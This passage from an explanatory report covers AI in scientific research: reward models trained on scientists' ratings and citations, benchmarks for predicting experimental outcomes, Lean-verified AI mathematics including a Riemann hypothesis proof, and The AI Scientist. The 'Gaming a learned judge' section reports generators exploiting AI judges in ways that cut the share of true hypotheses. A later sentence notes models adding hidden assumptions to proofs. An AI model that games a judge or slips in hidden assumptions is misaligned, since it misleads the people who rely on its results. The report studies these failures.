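Training on scientists' ratings also helps. Bao and colleagues used their survey to train a reward model with 14 billion weights. It gives each hypothesis a score, s, and treats the probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to hypothesis B as

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual choices more likely. On pairs of biology hypotheses held back from training, the model correctly predicted which one the scientist would find more novel in 69% of cases, more feasible in 62% and more probable in 67%. Guessing would give 50%, and the best existing reward model scored between 49% and 55% across all fields.

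Bao and colleagues add that their model did better than human reviewers, who agree with one another on 61% of pairs. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the 61% comes from reviews of conference papers, many of them in computer science, and doesn't show how often two biologists would agree about the survey's hypotheses.

### A judge trained on citations, and a generator trained on the judge

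Citations are already on record, so they are cheaper to collect than surveys of thousands of scientists. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train one model to judge ideas and then another to generate them.

1. They took 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and made about 720,000 pairs. The two papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations.
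2. They showed a language model the titles and abstracts of a pair. The model reasoned about them and chose the paper it expected to have more citations. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers, and called the result Scientific Judge.
3. They gave a second model, Scientific Thinker, a recent paper and had it write several ideas for follow-up research. Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that beat five of the other seven would score 0.71.
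4. Training then made Scientific Thinker more likely to write ideas like the winners.

The second step turns a matter of taste into a verifiable task, because anyone can look up which paper has more citations. The third step has no verifier, so Scientific Thinker depends on Scientific Judge's accuracy on unpublished ideas.

The table shows how often the larger judge, with 30 billion weights, chose the right paper. Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper again when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25%.

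| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

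The result for 2025 is the most informative, because the judge trained only on earlier papers. It evidently learned something that lasts at least a year. The improvement in physics and mathematics shows that some of what makes a computer science paper popular also matters in those fields. The judge still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers matched on author and institution, or on topic, so it wasn't just recognising famous authors or fashionable topics. But GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, so the training mainly brought a smaller model up to the level of a much stronger one.

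The evidence for the generator is weaker. Three other language models compared its ideas with those it had written before training, and preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an ordinary small model in place of Scientific Judge, the new ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning from citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

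### Comparing AI's ideas with later papers

Another approach is to give AI only the literature up to some date and see whether it proposes what researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for four areas of computer science. Agents based on six models searched papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The study then compared the proposals' ideas and citations with those of papers from 2026.

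Two people in the same field rarely write the same paper, so Zhong and colleagues first measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents' proposals reached about 26% of that level of similarity on citations and 18% on ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised these figures only slightly.

The agents were better at choosing problems than at solving them. When Llama 4 Scout was given topics in machine-learning systems, for example, its proposals shared a problem with 10% of the human papers but an approach with only 0.9%. The human papers also matched one another less often on approach (4%) than on problem (28%), because an approach is more specific.

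Eleven reviewers then compared 96 proposals with 96 of the human papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, so most of these were probably not good ideas that people had overlooked. However, the reviewers weren't fully blind. They identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, though they also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI-generated work.

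Matching later papers is a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but received the worst reviews. The human researchers also had an advantage, because someone writing in June 2026 could read what colleagues had posted in January, while the agents' library stopped in December. Published papers describe work that succeeded well enough to publish, so reviewers expected the ideas in them to succeed more often than untested proposals. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might have done better.

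*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used later papers to check an AI judge. A model wrote 200 ideas about AI research, supposedly based on the literature before June 2023. Half came from a version that could search that literature and half from one that couldn't. Each idea scored points if it resembled a paper from the next 30 months, and more if that paper was highly cited or appeared at a leading conference. The ideas written with a literature search scored 2.5 times as high as the others, but the AI judge rated the two groups almost equally.

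Among the ideas written with a search, those the judge called more novel did worse (a correlation of −0.29). The judge favoured ambitious "unified frameworks" that matched nothing published later. But the model's training data ran to December 2023, so they could have included some of the papers it was supposed to predict. Jiang points out that the score also penalises any idea too original for other people to have had within 30 months.

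### Learning one researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each researcher instead of averaging the opinions of many scientists. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of ratings, then used the reward model to train a small generator for that researcher.

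The two people had similar tastes. A reward model trained on the first person's ratings ordered 77% of that person's pairs correctly and 75% of the other's. A reward model trained on the ratings of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 ordered only 54% and 46% of pairs correctly for the two people, but 91% for another language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The reward models received slightly different inputs, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, developers who use one AI to check whether another has good taste may be measuring a taste that AI models share with each other but not with people.

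The personal generators beat GPT-4.1, a much older general model, in 19 of 30 comparisons for one researcher and 17 of 30 for the other. If each comparison had an even chance of going either way, the generators would win at least 19 about 10% of the time and at least 17 about 29% of the time. The human results are encouraging but could easily be luck.

### Popularity and truth

None of these measures shows whether a hypothesis is true. Citations partly measure how many people work on a topic, and a famous mistake can collect many citations from papers that refute it. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Chemists in 1860 would have rated Prout's idea about atomic weights poorly.

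An earlier pair of studies shows how much opinions of an idea can depend on its presentation. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from AI and from experts, in a study with more than 100 researchers in language processing. According to Jiang's summary, raters found AI's ideas more novel but less feasible. In a follow-up, researchers carried out ideas from both groups, and Zhong and colleagues report that AI's initial advantage narrowed.

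Popularity is still worth predicting for some purposes. An experiment that shows whether a gene codes for an enzyme can't show whether the answer matters, but other scientists' interest is some evidence of that. A funder choosing between problems might reasonably use a judge trained on citations. The objection is more serious for a laboratory choosing between hypotheses about the same problem, because it wants to know which one is true.

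### Predicting results in advance

Several groups have therefore tested AI directly against experimental results. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) described real laboratory experiments to AI agents and asked them to rank the possible outcomes. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, each with a different additive, by how much product they yielded. The agents could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours, but were forbidden to look up the answer. The test included 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from experiments with unpublished results.

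The score is a rank correlation. If no two results are tied, it equals

1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. Swapping the middle two of four candidates, for example, gives 0.8.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.478, but a safety filter against biological misuse stopped it on 56 of the 100 published tasks, including every one in medicine. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at its medium effort setting. Across all models, a typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order. Tu and colleagues left out experiments with obvious trends and favoured tasks that GPT-6 Astra found difficult in an informative way, so these scores may understate how well AI predicts ordinary experiments.

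On the unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 versions tested did better than chance, but their success depended heavily on what they had to predict. All 13 ranked battery electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conduct ions. When they ranked similar electrolytes by the range of voltages each can withstand, they did no better than chance, and often worse.

GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest effort setting but did not rank the outcomes measurably better. The agents' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents made similar mistakes, so a laboratory would gain less than it might expect from taking a vote among several of them.

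Machine-learning experiments are easier to run in large numbers. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs that learn tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Five models predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half their variation with the actual results. Every model underestimated large changes in score, and none favoured its own proposals.

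Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues also estimate that choosing the idea the AI ranks highest captures, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain over an average idea that choosing the best one would bring. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%. If the same model applied to Tu and colleagues' laboratory tasks, where the correlation was 0.478, choosing the top-ranked candidate would capture roughly half of the possible gain, which would be very useful to a laboratory that can test only one candidate in a hundred.

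The figures for machine learning probably overstate how well AI would do in everyday research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be designed to make the program worse, so that good and bad results would be about equally common. Spotting a deliberately harmful change is likely easier than choosing among changes that were all meant to help.

To use predictions safely, a laboratory also needs to know which ones to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from around the end of 2025 answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time when they thought a result was easy to predict without doing the experiment, and about 5% of the time when they thought it was impossible. The models were right about 20% of the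 time however confident they were.

That result partly answers the objection that expert opinion measures only familiarity, since the experts were accurate when they were confident. It also suggests that, with models of that generation, AI could rank the candidates and a scientist could decide when the ranking is good enough to replace a test.

### Gaming a learned judge

An imperfect judge is fairly safe to use for choosing from a fixed list, because a judge that is right slightly more often than chance still improves the choice on average. Training a generator to score well with the judge is riskier, because the generator can drift towards hypotheses that the judge overrates.

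Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured this in a setting where they could check every hypothesis. One of their two data sets records the accuracy of every neural network in a large family of designs. A typical hypothesis is that a certain change to the design helps more when another part has a certain setting. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, only 198 are true, so random guesses would be right 11% of the time. When Yang and Shi simply asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for ten hypotheses, 79% were true. But the data set is well known in machine learning, so the model may have read about it.

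Yang and Shi then had software repeatedly rewrite the generator's instructions so that an AI judge would give its hypotheses higher scores for novelty and quality. The scores rose, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the generator and the data set. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the network designs, the share fell from 79% to 43%.

This happened because the new instructions banned the two types of hypothesis that were most often true, on the grounds that "experts find them obvious". The judge tended to give higher marks for novelty to hypotheses that other models rated improbable. If those ratings are at all accurate, a judge that rewards improbable hypotheses will favour false ones. This was a single run of the optimising software, so it shows that the problem can be severe but not how common it is.

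In another run, the software was rewarded for finding hypotheses that were true but that other models doubted, and it produced much better instructions. These told the generator to write 30 hypotheses and keep the ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. In new tests, 83% of the hypotheses were true, compared with 79% when the generator was simply asked for hypotheses, and the average number that were both true and doubted rose from 3.5 to 5.2 out of ten. However, much of the improvement came from about ten recurring hypotheses, and Yang and Shi tested the method fully with only one model and one data set.

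Gu and colleagues expected their generators to exploit the reward models, for example with polished wording or claims about experiments nobody had done. So they had another model rewrite every idea in neutral language before scoring it, and a third model deduct points for faults such as unsupported claims. An AI judge preferred the full version to one trained without the deductions in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to one trained without the rewriting in 45 of 76. The deductions clearly mattered, but all the judges in this test were AI models, and a generator could learn to exploit those too.

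### What only new experiments can show

Predicting a result is easier than choosing what to study. In Tu and colleagues' tasks, a scientist had already picked the question, the candidates and the measurement. An agent that ranks 13 additives well may be unable to suggest a fourteenth that works better. The AI hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey were proposed answers to open questions, but the study measured only how probable scientists thought they were, and nobody knows how many are true.

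Past results can't show whether an AI can tell good hypotheses from bad, because scientists rarely test the hypotheses they reject. Suppose an AI picks 20 hypotheses from a list, a laboratory tests them, and six turn out to be true. If five of 20 hypotheses picked at random from the same list would also have been true, the AI contributed almost nothing. To estimate how many would be true by chance, the laboratory has to test some of the hypotheses that the AI rejected. It should also test some that scientists chose from the same list, since the practical question is usually whether AI chooses better than they do.

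Such a trial needs to be fairly large. If scientists' choices succeed 10% of the time and AI's 20%, a laboratory would have to test about 200 hypotheses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a cell assay, those 400 tests would fill slightly more than one 384-well plate, before repeats. If each test takes months of work with mice, few laboratories could run the trial.

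## AI results in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

In mathematics, a computer can often check an AI's proof within hours, provided that someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. By comparison, it would take hundreds of laboratory tests to find out whether AI chooses better biological hypotheses than scientists do. If slow checking is the main obstacle for AI in other fields, AI should be doing very well in mathematics.

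### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. In a journal article, mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A Lean proof must include all of them, though software can supply many of the routine ones. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a few axioms and earlier steps by a fixed set of rules.

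Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof has three steps:

1. Call the two even numbers m and n. By the definition, m = a + a and n = b + b for some a and b.
2. Propose a + b as the r for the sum.
3. Rearrange (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b), citing theorems about the order of addition.

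The kernel checks that the cited theorems turn the first expression into the second. If the author had proposed a + n in step 2, the two sides wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof.

But the kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, and a theorem that involves subtraction may mean something unexpected. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is a correct theorem because there are no such primes. So a person still has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

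### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals 0. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero has a real part of ½, except for the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

AI made progress on the hypothesis twice in the months before the proof. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to settle it. Claude failed, but it found a smaller new result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver.

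On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. By his account, he set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he identified the realistic setting closest to that version. Claude then did more and more of the work and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. One proof of that version relies on repeated roots, such as the double root of (x − 1)², which mathematicians can detect by differentiating. Differentiation doesn't work on whole numbers, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the original problem. Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric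 function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million.

An illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The hardest stage uses the theta lifts to show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit on long stretches of the number line. If a zero had a real part greater than ½, those sums would exceed the limit somewhere, so no such zero exists. The zeros lie symmetrically around ½, so a zero with a smaller real part would have a mirror image with a larger one, and is therefore excluded too.

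The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years. Yet the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct the next day. They used four criteria for AI-written proofs that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains how the proof meets each one:

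1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit the proof.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's final theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages, so a bug in Lean's own kernel can't explain the result.

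*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the independent kernels took less than 28 minutes to check the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also looked for hidden assumptions, which some models have learned to add when they write proofs about programs. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

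People had very little to read, since *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the files, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. The release also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, with separate formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines those statements clause by clause. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If Alpöge had written "at least 0", they would have been false, because some L-functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. The kernel would have exposed that mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof, but it would not have exposed a range so narrow that the theorem became trivial.

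### Counterexamples and unpublished problems

Some results are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns polynomial formulas that move the points of the plane, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of such a formula measures how much it stretches areas near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial formula must undo the move, as (x, y) → (x − y², y) does in this example.

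In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude had found in three dimensions. Confirming such a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the formula sends to the same place, which shows that the formula has no inverse. Fortune (2026) reports that the result appeared in the afternoon and that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

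The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026, and that many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then. Nine outside mathematicians verified the counterexample.

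For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research and kept them unpublished, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. One part of Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and another looks for flaws in the proofs and sends flawed ones back for revision.

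The entrants ran their own systems in that first round, and the organisers did not verify how much people had helped. For a second round, the organisers ran every system themselves and had 30 mathematicians assess the answers. First Proof problems are also easier than open conjectures in one respect. The people who set them already had short proofs, so entrants knew that each could be solved in a few pages.

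### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for the best answer to a problem when a program can score the candidates. One suitable problem is Wei's puzzle of packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. A person supplies a program that outputs positions for the 11 hexagons, and a scoring program that rejects overlaps and measures the outer hexagon. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

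1. Language models receive some of the best programs so far and write altered versions of them.
2. The scoring program runs each new version and scores its result.
3. AlphaEvolve keeps the highest scorers and uses them as parents for the next generation.

Most changes make a program worse, but a bad change wastes only the time it takes to run the program, and small improvements accumulate over many generations. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve has helped design the company's chips, improved the analysis of genomic data and helped Tao solve open problems posed by Erdős.

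A packing proves that the outer hexagon can be that small, but not that a smaller one is impossible. Ruling out a smaller one requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement, and a search that scores one arrangement at a time can't supply that.

### Counting the solved problems

Companies publicise their successes, so a list of famous results could mislead. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, either by AI or by people, most of whom relied heavily on it. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

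The post also found evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The idea is plausible because a counterexample is a single object, which a machine might find by trying a great many candidates, whereas a proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share as the post did for AI, 78 of 372, in a large batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

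Mentions in papers measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard or important it is. But the ranking has the advantage that no AI company chose the problems.

The October release also shows how often AI fails. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, or roughly 9%. The company counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. Within four days, it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, so a 9% success rate is affordable here, though it would be ruinous for a company running clinical trials.

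### A calculation in theoretical physics

Parts of theoretical physics are almost as easy to check as mathematics. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former physicist who writes about science, used his blog to challenge AI companies to solve a problem from his old field using computing that an ordinary academic could afford. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) that he wanted a hard calculation because nobody knows how difficult a new idea is to find until someone finds it.

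The problem concerned a scattering amplitude, which physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. They calculate it as a series of corrections called loops, and most calculations stop at two or three because the work grows exponentially with the number of loops. In a simplified theory that physicists use to test their methods, a group around Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and von Hippel asked for the ninth.

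Within weeks, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had done it. They had given a publicly available model a one-sentence description of the problem and afterwards asked only for progress reports every few hours, according to the Chinese news report *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026). Claude used a method that Dixon's group had helped to develop. It starts with a large family of possible functions and eliminates those that break known physical rules until only the answer is left.

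Claude calculated the amplitude by two independent methods, and the results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Each calculation cost about $1,000 to $2,000. The agreement makes an arithmetic error unlikely, but both methods could have started from the same wrong assumption. Dixon's own verification of the result largely removes that worry. Checking the result didn't require a particle collider, because the question was what the theory implies rather than whether it correctly describes nature.

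Von Hippel is fairly restrained about the achievement in his follow-up post, 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026). The method was a clear recipe that several papers had refined. He had expected the ninth loop to need either a new technique or a lot of computing power, but it needed neither. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article, and he hasn't seen the logs of Claude's work, but he points out that other physicists can try the same model on similar problems and would soon notice any exaggeration. He thinks we can learn little from the result about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a physicist with a spare $1,000 can now do.

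### How far cheap checking explains the results

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already written. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so no model could have copied the proof from its training data. Many of the results combine known methods. OpenAI's paper on the 7/8 bound, for instance, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also work this way, and a new combination can settle an old question.

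The results also fit the argument that AI advances fastest where checking is easy. However, AI doesn't seem to need a formal check while it looks for a proof. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's description of an earlier set of results, whose solutions cost about $2,000 in computing in total. The model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then translated them into Lean. Aletheia's internal checker also reads ordinary prose. Easy checking may therefore matter most during training, when a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, and at the end, when it lets outsiders accept a proof they couldn't read.

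Mathematics also differs from biology in that it doesn't require new data, which could explain much of the gap. The proof of a theorem follows from known axioms, so a good enough reasoner can find it without any new information, but nobody can work out by reasoning alone which yeast gene codes for an enzyme. Even if a biologist could check a hypothesis instantly, she would still need measurements to form a good one. We can't tell from AI's success in mathematics how much is due to easy checking and how much to not needing data, because mathematics has both advantages.

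### Who chose the problems

These results are weaker evidence about scientific taste, because people had already chosen nearly all of the problems. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) wryly describes the new way to do research as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publicise, pasting it into a language model with some encouragement, and waiting an hour or two.

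People had also put a lot of work into stating the problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, and when Erdős had stated one ambiguously, Bloom worked out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A model that solves a problem from the site benefits from both Erdős's judgement and Bloom's.

Tao (2026) argues that good problems are scarce, even though anyone can make up an unlimited number of problems. Asking for a very distant digit of pi is easy, for example, but the answer would teach mathematicians nothing. AI is using up good problems faster than mathematicians replace them. If good problems run low, AI will have to propose new ones itself or wait for people to do so. Proposing them would test its taste much better than solving problems that other people chose.

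Solving a hard problem also takes judgement about which approach to pursue, and AI deserves some credit for this. Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain was a good guess about what would work. The August by-product is also interesting, because Claude was looking for something else when it found the result, yet offered to write it up as a paper. But Alpöge chose the overall approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and a model that can easily make thousands of attempts at a problem doesn't need to guess well very often.

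### Proofs that nobody has read

Computers certified the Riemann proof in a day, but no person understood it yet, as KIberblick notes. Within two days, Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 smaller claims, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean files for some steps. On 25 November a shortened Lean proof of about 76,000 lines appeared, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that too. The new version is less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of the 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, but 76,000 lines of code are still a lot to understand.

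Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns in Google DeepMind's essay of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Lean can take over the checking, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but expects some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 cases. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding and the applications to AI. This may already be starting, since four other papers in the October release cite the one on the 7/8 bound.

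People still do much of the checking. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, which left more than 200 for someone to read or formalise. Leech and colleagues wrote that, even for the results with Lean proofs, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests against a Caltech event at which participants prompt language models to solve open problems, with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter argues that mathematicians then have to verify the results, explain them and sometimes discredit them, without pay or acknowledgement.

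Some of the biggest results have also led to disputes over credit. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. A proof checker can't detect missing credit, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. But without accurate credit, anyone measuring AI's contribution will count other people's ideas as the AI's.

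## AI systems that do computational research from idea to paper

A Lean proof that passes the checker is correct, so mathematicians only have to decide how much it matters. Other computational research is harder to judge, even when each experiment takes only an hour. The result may come from a bug, an unfair comparison or a lucky run, and a sound result may still be useless. Developers have tried to automate this kind of research mainly in machine learning, where nearly every experiment runs on a computer.

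### The AI Scientist, step by step

The best-known attempt is The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. As Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, it gives existing language models a series of jobs:

1. Ideas. A person names an area of machine learning. A model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.
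2. Experiments. A model writes code, runs it and takes notes on the results. If the code crashes, a model reads the error message and tries to repair it.
3. Writing. A model fills in a blank conference template section by section from the notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite.
4. Review. A program called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews, following the guidelines of a leading conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

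The system has two modes. In the template mode, a person supplies working code for a small standard experiment, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then modifies that code to run up to five experiments, each limited to two hours.

In the open-ended mode, it writes its own starting code and goes through four stages. It gets a basic version working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it builds a tree of programs, each of which is adapted from an earlier one and has an hour to run. Unlike AlphaEvolve, it has no test written for the task, so a language model judges which programs look most promising.

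Lu and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer predicts a conference's decisions about as well as people do. On papers from 2025, which its model couldn't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones) was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference. But the Automated Reviewer was more lenient. It would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, who turned down about half of the good papers.

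Such a lenient reviewer is a poor filter for mass-produced papers. If 100 papers in 1,000 deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of them and 468 others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. For the human reviewers, the figure would be 24%.

### Three papers at a workshop

To see how human reviewers would judge the system's papers, Lu and colleagues submitted three from its open-ended mode to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were reviewing came from AI, but not which ones.

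One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Given three papers of average quality for the workshop, it would be expected to accept about two, and would accept one or none about 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore consistent with papers of average quality or somewhat worse. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which this workshop had asked for.

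People had also picked the three papers, selecting the most promising outputs at each stage without changing the text or the code. According to the author contributions in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the system, Yamada and Lange each read and validated many AI-generated papers to choose the submissions. A typical paper from the system would presumably have done worse.

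Lu and colleagues report that their own researchers judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. Common problems included undeveloped ideas, code that didn't correctly carry out the main idea, weak methods, repeated figures and inaccurate citations. Lu and colleagues expect later versions to improve because papers written by newer models score higher, but those scores come from the lenient Automated Reviewer.

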